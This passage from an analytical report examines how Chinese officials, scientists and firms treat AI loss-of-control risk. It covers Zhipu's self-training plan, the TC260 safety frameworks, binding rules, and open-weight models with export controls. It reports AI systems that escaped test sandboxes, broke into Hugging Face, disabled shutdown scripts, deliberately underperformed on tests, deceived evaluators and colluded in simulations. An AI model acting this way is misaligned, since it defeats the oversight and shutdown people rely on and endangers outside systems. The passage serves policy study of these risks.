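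Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gave the reporters two explanations. American laboratories are further ahead, so their staff may see more dangerous behaviour, and Chinese researchers lack the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. If the gap in ability is the main cause, Chinese engineers should become more worried as their models improve. If the difference in evaluation culture is the main cause, they could build equally dangerous models without noticing the danger.

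Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, drew a practical conclusion from the first explanation. He told reporters in Shanghai that American developers might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot, so Chinese developers might have to move faster until they "could also feel the risks" (The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) noted that Qian shared Xu's premise. Xu also said that China had to balance development against risk.

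Xu's argument has some merit, since researchers learn a good deal about dangerous behaviour by studying models that show it. But speeding up until the danger becomes obvious leaves little time to respond. Huawei also has an interest in faster development, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment required. That is probably not Xu's whole motive, since he said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet existing demand.

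The stronger objection is that Chinese models have already shown some of the behaviour that worries American laboratories. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Explained* (2026). A foreign government's testers found this, which suggests that Qian's second explanation matters at least as much as her first.

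A New York Times report offers other reasons. *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of it, says that many people in Chinese technology circles and media regard the warnings as "fear marketing" meant to slow Asian competitors. Jie Cai, who works on AI safety at Tsinghua, said that people in the industry often ignore such discussions because they think AI is at a very early stage. Another interviewee said it is hard to convince the Party that something inside a computer threatens it, because the authorities can cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones.

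Cutting the power would work against a system in one building but would do much less against one that had copied itself to servers abroad. Liang Fang, who heads AI safety work at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, offered the cultural explanation that Chinese thought treats people and technology as parts of one nature and lacks the Western fear of a creation that turns on its maker. This may describe a general mood, but Yao and Zeng come from the same culture and have that fear.

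Some Chinese scholars distrust the term "existential risks". A commentary on the website of Tsinghua CISS, Fu Ying's centre, argues that governments compete to define AI risk, and that the term presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The risk could be real even if those companies benefit from the term. The centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, had called in April 2025 for China and the United States to rebuild trust to address "the existential risks of AI".

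### Zhipu's plan for AI that improves itself

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory and makes the GLM models. On 11 July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, sent staff a memo titled "The giant wave has arrived". He said the company would spend two years on a "Touch High" plan, aiming for AGI instead of quick revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* (2026).

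One part of the plan is "fully self training", which National Business Daily (2026) describes in *"巨浪已来"*. Because good human-written data is running out, AI systems would generate new training material by competing with one another. Zhipu would also let a system rewrite its own code inside a sandbox, a sealed environment for running risky software, so that progress no longer depended on the speed of human engineers. Tang suspects that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips for the same purpose.

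According to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* (2026), Tang also cites a Google DeepMind paper for the idea that even if no single AI system ever surpassed a person, the number of human-level systems running at once could grow tenfold a year, from an assumed 1,000 or so to 100 million in five years. Because the copies could freely share what they learned, he thinks that together they would already amount to superintelligence.

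Tang treats safety as part of the same programme. He promised spending on the order of ten billion yuan, well over a billion dollars, on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model makes decisions internally. This is a serious response to Yao's worry about deception, because a tester who could read a model's internal workings would not have to trust its behaviour. The sandbox is a weaker safeguard, since Kimi K3 got around one in August and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped theirs in the same month as Tang's memo.

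Tang's idea of safety also has a political side. He wants to write ethics, social norms and national law into the model's basic values, and says AI should be loyal to the country's laws. OhmyNews argues that values built in this deeply, unlike an external filter, could not be removed by later training. Nobody has shown this for any large model. If the method worked, it would serve both human control and state control, which fits two of the official meanings of "controllable" better than it fits Yao's concern.

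By November Tang was more open about the risks. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own development, a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. Tang is unusual among the heads of leading Chinese companies in having both named this danger and committed money to the technology that could cause it.

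People outside Zhipu also discuss AI self-improvement. Speakers at an AI conference in Beijing did so openly, according to the magazine article *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. In August 2026 the portal Sina ran a column by Yu (余华莘, 2026), *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, that introduces general readers to existential risk. Yu writes that AI able to do its own research could set off an intelligence explosion (智能爆炸, the unambiguous Chinese term) and that safeguards lag seriously behind.

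### What companies have promised and what testers have published

Zhipu was the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. 01.AI and MiniMax joined in Paris in February 2025. Signatories promise to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and the steps they will take on reaching them. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body guided by the industry ministry, produced a domestic version, and 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this version as a way for an international idea to become established in China.

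A promise to write a framework is much less useful than the framework itself. Tang's ten billion yuan is a budget, but outsiders would also need to know what test result would make Zhipu stop. The signatures still give outsiders a standard to hold the companies to.

More of the published testing has come from research institutes. Three of CnAISDA's members, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and a research academy under the industry ministry, have evaluated models. They have tested for problems ranging from output that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Chinese scientists have also released SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers biological, chemical and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

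Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, found in his newsletter *Import AI 422* that the risks in a Chinese testing paper match almost one-to-one those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on for their own models. In one experiment, the paper's researchers put AI agents into a simulated environment to see whether they would collude. They found a small amount of collusion, most of it from a version of DeepSeek-R1. Chinese developers therefore had access to evidence of a leading Chinese model's misbehaviour more than a year before Xu said that they might not yet be able to perceive such risks.

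### Tolerance, or a line that officials keep

The scientists may speak candidly because the government tolerates the subject, and the evidence for this is strong. Yao spoke of elimination at a conference the government hosts, and received a letter of praise from Xi the same year. Zeng kept his seat on a national committee after warning of extinction at the UN, and People's Daily later printed his case for going slower. The government also let the same people found a national body and speak for China abroad, which it would probably not have done if it wanted them to be silent.

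The other reading is that scholars may give warnings that serving officials may not. Fu fits this reading well, since she had left the foreign ministry long before she urged the great powers in the *South China Morning Post* to cooperate on catastrophic risks. Xi, still in office, went no further in Shanghai than warning of loss of control. But *Qiushi* printed the survival warning without attributing it to a scientist, so the distinction has not always held.

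The two readings are compatible, and tolerance seems better supported, though it has not faced a hard test. The pause letter that Zeng signed in 2023 would mostly have stopped American laboratories, and Yao and Xue usually address governments in general. If a prominent scientist publicly asked Beijing to halt Zhipu's self-training project, the response would reveal much more about what officials will accept. What they accept can also change, as it did when Xi took up the phrase about human control.

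## What do China's rules and technical frameworks do about loss of control?

China's binding AI rules mostly apply once a product reaches the public, and they mainly cover the content it produces. A company such as Zhipu doesn't need a regulator's permission to start training a model that rewrites its own code. Officials address loss of control largely through advice, above all the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. The advice has become more specific each year, and regulators have begun to turn parts of it into standards.

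### Three frameworks in two years

TC260 writes the framework with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might one day copy itself, gain outside resources and try to take control from people | AI's intelligence might first leap suddenly | AI already shows signs of improving itself; some models have deceived testers or refused to stop |
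| Its place in the text | Last of the "ethical risks" | A governing principle | A governing principle, with disobedience listed as a flaw in models themselves |
| Main countermeasures | Explainable models, filtered training data, limits on what a service may do, tracing of end use | Human final decisions, circuit breakers, one-click control, grading of risks | Identities and minimum permissions for agents, human approval of risky acts, five risk levels, three layers of testing |

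TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbearing. TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The official English text calls this "a risk", while Reuters translated the Chinese more cautiously, as something that "could not be ruled out", in a report published by The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

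TC260's 2024 advice was better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control. It asked developers to make models easier to explain, keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, limit each service to a preset scope, and trace its end use. Its measures against ethical risks begin with filtering training data and checking outputs. These steps can reduce discrimination, but they seem unlikely to stop a system from copying itself to another computer.

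The Straits Times reports that in version 2.0, TC260 added the possibility that AI would make an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then start to gather resources and seek power. Testers can see a dangerous ability coming when a model improves gradually, but after a sudden leap, its safeguards would have been designed for a weaker system. TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its principles, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

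The countermeasures also improved. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 advised developers to keep the final decision with people at critical stages, and to build "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker shuts a system off automatically when it crosses a limit, while one-click control lets a person shut it off. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes, writing that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations.

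A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), citing industry reports, describes models that kept working after a user ordered them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. It describes others that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result. Still others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores, much as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July. TC260 names no model or company.

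TC260 also reclassified disobedient AI. In 2024 it treated the problem as an ethical question about the future, but version 3.0 lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the safety risks of models, alongside hallucinations. AI that escapes human control altogether is still listed as a possible "secondary" risk. The reclassification matters in practice because engineers can test a model for a flaw, but they have little to work on when the danger is ethical and distant.

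The preface goes further than the box. TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says that whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". TC260 words this cautiously, but it was describing self-improvement as already under way two months before *Qiushi* published its article on the "intelligence explosion".

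### What version 3.0 asks developers to do

TC260's other main change was to give agents and robots their own sections. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in a state television interview, republished as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that what an agent does in virtual space can now affect the physical world. TC260 gives the example of an agent that breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate task and starts a cyberattack that nobody ordered.

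The framework's appendix on agents treats them rather like employees, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they revoke its credentials and clear any processes left running. These measures are sensible because they limit the damage an agent can do even if it has the wrong goal. Their weakness is that somebody has to judge in advance which operations are high-risk, which is hard if an agent can combine many small steps in the way Zhong Yan described.

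TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. Version 2.0 used the same three factors, and Sheehan and Singer report that its drafters wanted each sector's regulator to adapt the grades to its own field. This works well for a hospital diagnostic tool but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model still in the laboratory, because no sector's regulator is responsible for it.

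Testing is the third part of the advice. In a television report published as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Yao's worry about deception applies to all three layers, and TC260 itself says such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluation.

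Testers also need an agreed definition of what they are testing for. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI loss of control in Chinese-language literature. It proposed two aspects: a system stops working as its rules or people's wishes require, and people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first can occur without the second, as when a chatbot ignores an instruction but its operator can still switch it off. The shutdown cases in version 3.0 are more worrying because they involve both.

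The framework also covers concerns quite different from loss of control. In the same chapter as deceptive models, TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI, as it had in 2024. Chinese planners do worry about these controls, but their inclusion shows that China's and the United States' long lists of AI risks may not cover the same risks. Brian Tse, who runs the safety consultancy Concordia AI, told CNA in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

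In the government's main technical document on AI safety, TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", as it did in version 1.0. In the same paragraph, it says that common norms on AI's "catastrophic risks" still need active research, and it later names danger to human survival as a reason for timely action.

### What binds a developer

Chatbot companies must follow the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, as well as the CAC's measures. The most important of these measures are still the generative AI rules of July 2023, which require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

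TC260's 2024 guidance on basic security requirements shows what such an assessment involves. It lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly in the content a model learns from or produces, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer.

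Two newer sets of rules deal with deception and dependence. Since September 2025, companies have had to label text, images, sound and video made by AI, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Since 15 July 2026, the CAC's measures on human-like AI have applied to services that imitate a person's character and offer emotional company. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that providers suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over when a user talked of suicide. The measures aim to protect users from attachment and manipulation, which is a real safety concern but has little to do with AI escaping its developers' control.

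Guidance on AI agents comes closer to addressing loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. They asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document is a set of opinions, so it does not bind companies, although Reuters wrote that it "requires" developers to make these improvements. On 1 July TC260 issued a guideline on how to assess, deploy, run and retire agents, according to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* by USITO, an American technology trade office. The guideline is also advisory, but it covers how organisations can comply with laws that do bind them.

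### One model from training to release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a large general-purpose model and wants to sell it to the Chinese public as a chatbot that can also act as an agent. The table shows how the checks in force in late 2026 would apply.

| Stage | Legal check | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Duties under the 2023 rules and privacy law | Lawful sources, consent for personal information, respect for copyright |
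| Training | None aimed at the model's abilities | Nothing |
| Testing and use inside the company | None aimed at the model's abilities | Nothing |
| Before public launch | Security assessment and registration | Forbidden or harmful content, above all political content |
| At launch | Labelling rules | Whether people can tell that AI made the material |
| Launch as a companion | Human-like AI measures | Emotional dependence, harm to children and other vulnerable users |
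| After launch | Continuing content duties; reporting of cybersecurity incidents | Illegal output; attacks and breaches |

The rows for training and internal testing are empty because the 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. The exemption is reasonable, because universities and start-ups could hardly experiment if every prototype needed approval. But the behaviour in TC260's box, such as breaking out of a test environment, happens before launch. A company could spend a year using a powerful model to write code and design its successor before facing any check on the model itself.

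The assessment before launch also does not measure dangerous capability, meaning what a model could do to cause serious harm if someone wanted it to or if it acted on its own. An assessor asks the chatbot how to make a nerve agent, for example, and checks that it refuses. A capability test would check whether the model has the knowledge at all, because users may find a way round the refusal. It would also check whether the model can break into computers, copy itself or tell when it is being watched. No published Chinese rule appears to require developers to run such tests, and none appears to specify which results should stop a release.

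None of the checks in the table would have tested for the way Kimi K3 got round its British testers' sandbox. Chinese developers may still run such tests voluntarily, and existing standards allow them to commission a third party to assess their models. However, The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has called for.

Even this advice has gone further than the testing needed to support it. Three days after the release of version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He called for these gaps to be filled urgently, 央广网 reported. These are fairly ordinary security problems. If China lacks routine testing for them,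 it probably also lacks it for harder problems such as deception by a model, which testers understand less well.

### Emergency planning

In February 2025 the State Council revised its National Emergency Response Plan, which sets out how government bodies prepare for and respond to disasters. The plan now includes AI safety among the risks they should watch, much as the 2024 plenum had put its AI clause among emergencies. Provincial officials who plan for floods and epidemics therefore have a reason to ask who would deal with an AI accident.

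TC260 made the response system part of its principle on loss of control. In version 3.0 it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". The Chinese text uses the phrase "promote the building of" this system, which suggests that much of it does not exist yet. TC260 also calls for companies to have their own procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems.

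Some of this already has legal force. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. A hospital would have to report an attack if an AI agent escaped a laboratory and shut down its computers, but the rule would probably not apply if a model disabled its own shutdown script during a test and engineers contained it, because no network would have suffered an incident. Regulators would learn most from reports of these contained failures, which would warn them before any harm is done. The system for sharing AI risk information in the industry ministry's manufacturing plan could one day collect such reports.

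An emergency plan for loss of control would also have to settle questions that flood plans do not. Someone would need the power to order a company to stop a model and the technical knowledge to tell whether it had stopped. If the model had copied itself to servers abroad, Chinese officials would need immediate help from foreign governments. The published texts give these officials a general duty to respond but little guidance on how to make these decisions.

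### The state of a general AI law

China still has no general AI law, and the prospects for the planned one have shifted several times since the government first announced it in 2023. The closest provision in national law is an article on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no new duties.

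In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. Research is an early stage of Chinese law-making, before the government sends a bill to the legislature. A month later, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "continued efforts to improve laws and regulations" when he presented version 3.0, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Neither is reported to have given a date for new legislation.

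Beijing may see no hurry to legislate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said the government had become much more cautious about AI legislation than it was a few years earlier, and that the CAC was keeping its influence through the yearly framework. The CAC has since issued binding rules on human-like AI, but the description still fits the government's approach to loss of control. Frameworks have the advantage that TC260 can rewrite them every year. In 2024 it would not have known to ask for agent identities, and a law passed then might now be out of date.

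Unlike a yearly framework, a law could give a specific agency the power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, and could set penalties large enough to matter to a big company. A ministry's own measures can impose only limited fines. Until there is a law, the government can still pressure a company informally, as it often has, but neither the company nor outsiders can know beforehand what would prompt it to act.

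### Are the frameworks only words?

There are fair grounds for scepticism about China's technical frameworks. TC260 has published three voluntary documents, each listing more dangers than the last, while the binding rules still deal mainly with content. Sheehan and Singer say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules is to control politically sensitive content, and they expect it to stay that way. The frameworks also come with an official English translation, which makes it easier for diplomats to cite them as proof of China's good conduct.

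The setting, however, suggests a domestic audience. TC260 released version 2.0 at the CAC's cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the document was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. Version 3.0 came out at the same annual event. Wen Yuheng said that companies are not obliged to follow the document, but a regulator can measure them against it. Ignoring it is risky for a company because it was written under the guidance of the CAC, which also decides whether to register the company's products.

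Chinese guidance often comes before binding standards. In September 2024, TC260 warned in version 1.0 of its framework that people might not recognise unlabelled AI material, and it advised developers to label outputs clearly. In January 2025, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. By September 2025, labelling standards were final and in effect, making the advice an obligation within a year.

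That example shows how quickly the system can move, but labelling was an easy case. The CAC had already required labels on many deepfakes since 2023, an inspector can see whether a label is there, and the rule helps the state police false information. None of this is true of loss of control. Sheehan and Singer note that methods for measuring AI's dangers are immature everywhere, and a regulator can hardly require companies to pass a test that nobody knows how to design.

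The standards for agents will be a better test. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first of its kind in the world. The government already has a standard on agent identity, but its GB/Z code marks it as guidance. The mandatory standard would be stronger if it required proof that an operator can stop an agent and that the agent stays within its permissions while attempting a difficult task. If the standard covers only identity records and content filters, the sceptic will have been largely right.

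Officials do seem to want safeguards against models escaping control. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. An agent standard could address some of that danger once a product is on sale, but it would not necessarily cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, where the self-improvement mentioned in TC260's preface would happen first.

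## Why does China keep releasing open-weight models despite the risks it names?

China has few rules for powerful models that companies use only internally, and it also lets companies give such models away. Most of its leading developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off a customer who uses it to attack computer networks, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have copied, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. If Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, these releases should worry them more than most of what their companies do.

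### What China gains from openness

Officials have still encouraged openness. The State Council made open-source software one of the eight supports of AI Plus in 2025, and in Shanghai in July 2026 Xi called on governments to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them, though some observers thought Xi's call settled the matter. Webster points out that Xi's next proposal was about control, and that the 2023 generative AI rules commit the state to equal emphasis on the two.

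Open weights help AI spread through China's economy because a factory or a city government can run a model on its own servers without paying a licence fee or sending its data elsewhere. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay on the state of AI worldwide, says the leading Chinese models cost a small fraction as much to use as comparable American closed models, in some cases less than a tenth.

Open weights win foreign users who might not otherwise trust a Chinese supplier. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Chinese companies gave up revenue to gain trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina collection, called this a once-in-a-generation chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology while the United States had no cheap open alternative. That chance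 may already be shrinking, since Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight version of its strongest model, in August.

Releasing open weights also weakens the effect of American chip controls. A company that runs a closed model for its customers needs computing power for every question they ask. Users who download the weights supply their own, and foreign users may have chips that the controls bar from sale to China. Open release helps much less with training. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), and says China remains short of computing power compared with the United States.

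### How close the 2026 models are to the frontier

Zhou singles out three releases from the summer of 2026. All three use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model is used for any given task, so the table gives both total parameters and those active at one time.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters (active) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | Fourth of 189 models in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking |
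| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | August | about 1.6 trillion (about 49 billion) | Near the best closed models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | August | 743 billion (about 40 billion) | First on a CyberGym test of finding software flaws |

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier when it came out, ranking ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 overall. American companies then released stronger models. In late September, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 on its index. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported a comparison, cited by Xiaomi for its own open model, that had GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. DeepSeek's coding result deserves less weight because OpenAI said in February that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

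GLM-5.3's result matters most for safety. Zhou reports that it beat both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on that test, in which a model looks for weaknesses in code it can read. A model that is well behind overall can still be among the best at a skill attackers want.

The size of these models limits who can run them, at least a little. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so a user must own or rent several specialised servers. That would stop a teenager but not an intelligence agency or a rich criminal group.

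### What Chinese officials say about abuse

TC260 addressed the risks of open weights in version 2.0 of its safety framework, published in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer call the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those risks. TC260 warned that a defect in a popular base model could spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

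Its only technical remedy was to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from base models and open-source models. Such assessments could help developers catch inherited defects, but they would do little to prevent deliberate abuse, because criminals who have retrained a model to write malware will not submit it for assessment. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models. This would be useful if done before release, while the developer could still withhold the weights.

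In October 2026, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. The UK AI Security Institute's testing of Kimi K3 also raised the concern that Chinese models, like American ones, can evade the controls meant to restrict them.

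### The case that open models help defenders

Chinese developers argue that open weights help security teams by letting them inspect a model, adapt it and run it themselves. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, to analyse the intrusion because it had found more tightly restricted American models less useful. Investigators have to ask detailed questions about malicious code, and a model trained to refuse such questions may refuse to help them.

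Chinese officials have another reason to want capable open models. Anthropic has given its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that Mythos and another restricted American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. If Americans decide who gets the best defensive tools, hospitals and power companies in China and most other countries cannot count on getting them.

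But Hugging Face is a single case, and GLM-5.2 helped its investigators because the model refused fewer requests, which also makes it useful to attackers. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders repair their weaknesses. A large company may use an open model to find and fix its weaknesses within days, while a small clinic with no security staff may leave the same ones open for years. The argument that open models help defenders is also much weaker for biological weapons, because the human body can't be patched like software.

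### Why openness may not last

Schaefer thought Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models, both because larger models are more expensive to train and companies can earn more by charging for access, and because open models become more dangerous as they become more powerful. She still read Xi's speech as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source, and expected stricter rules on what companies may release.

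Ding and Anderson report that companies were adjusting their releases by November. Alibaba introduced the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Zhipu had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

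It is hard to tell whether Alibaba withheld the weights because it was worried about hackers or because it wanted to charge for its best product. The changes at Tencent and Moonshot are better evidence of concern about misuse, because removing an ability earns no money and makes the model less useful to legitimate security teams.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level where it was "actually possible to do harm". On that view, the models companies have released so far are below that level, and companies will have to be more careful once models reach it. CrowdStrike's findings suggest that models' cyber abilities have already reached that level.

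Developers can partly reduce the risk of misuse by leaving material on attacking computers out of a model's training, as Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, recommends. This makes abuse harder than training the model to refuse does, because a hacker who removes the refusals is left with a model that knows less about attacks. Li called the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but said no method could remove the risk completely. A determined group could still train the missing skills back in.

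### What the government has decided

The government was discussing limits on overseas access to Chinese AI models before Xi spoke in Shanghai. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times on 8 July, described meetings where officials discussed export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the wish to protect Chinese ones.

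On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 23 AI technologies, banning the export of six and requiring a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposed bans cover technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical systems, and models trained on the state's most sensitive data.

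Licensing would apply to a large model's weights, source code, architecture and training methods if the model met any one of three conditions. According to ChinaTalk, they are training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures that include overall ability, specialised skills and safety. No released Chinese model meets the computing condition, but Kimi K3 and three other models exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are smaller, although GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym might count as a top-ten ranking. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, so more models will soon qualify.

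The ministries designed their proposed export controls to spare open releases. The rules would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for open-sourcing AI. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that such exports could go ahead once registered. Xinhua reported that members of WAICO would get extra help with exports for training and shared technology. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model over the internet, because the ministry does not count that as exporting it, but a company would normally need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's computers.

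So far only a temporary registration rule is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports already under way. Registration evidently did little to slow DeepSeek and MiniMax. Within a week of the rule taking effect, both had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cites a social media account run by the state broadcaster.

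Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. In Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published two days later, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences still called the controls "proposed", and no final catalogue is known to have been issued by early December. The American law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the ministry had not released all the details of the easier procedures. Foreign businesses building on Chinese models therefore cannot be sure of getting later ones, though they can keep the versions they have downloaded. In the newspaper column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it could shut off the supply.

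### Fear of catastrophe or of leaking know-how?

Rebecca Arcesati asked in July whether limits on Chinese open models would come from real concern about alignment or from worry about losing technology and know-how. The draft only partly resolves this, but most of its details suggest worry about losing know-how.

The strongest evidence that the rule isn't meant to prevent catastrophe is how the ministries treat open-sourcing. A rule with that purpose would be strictest about releases that nobody can take back, but the ministries promise to approve open-source releases automatically. The top-ten condition also depends on a model's rank among its rivals, which is a better guide to its commercial value than to its danger, since the eleventh-best model in the world could be dangerous too. In answers to reporters that IT之家 reprinted, a ministry spokesperson promised to take technologies off the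 list once they were no longer advanced. Know-how loses its value with age, but an old model that can help make a pathogen remains dangerous unless defences improve.

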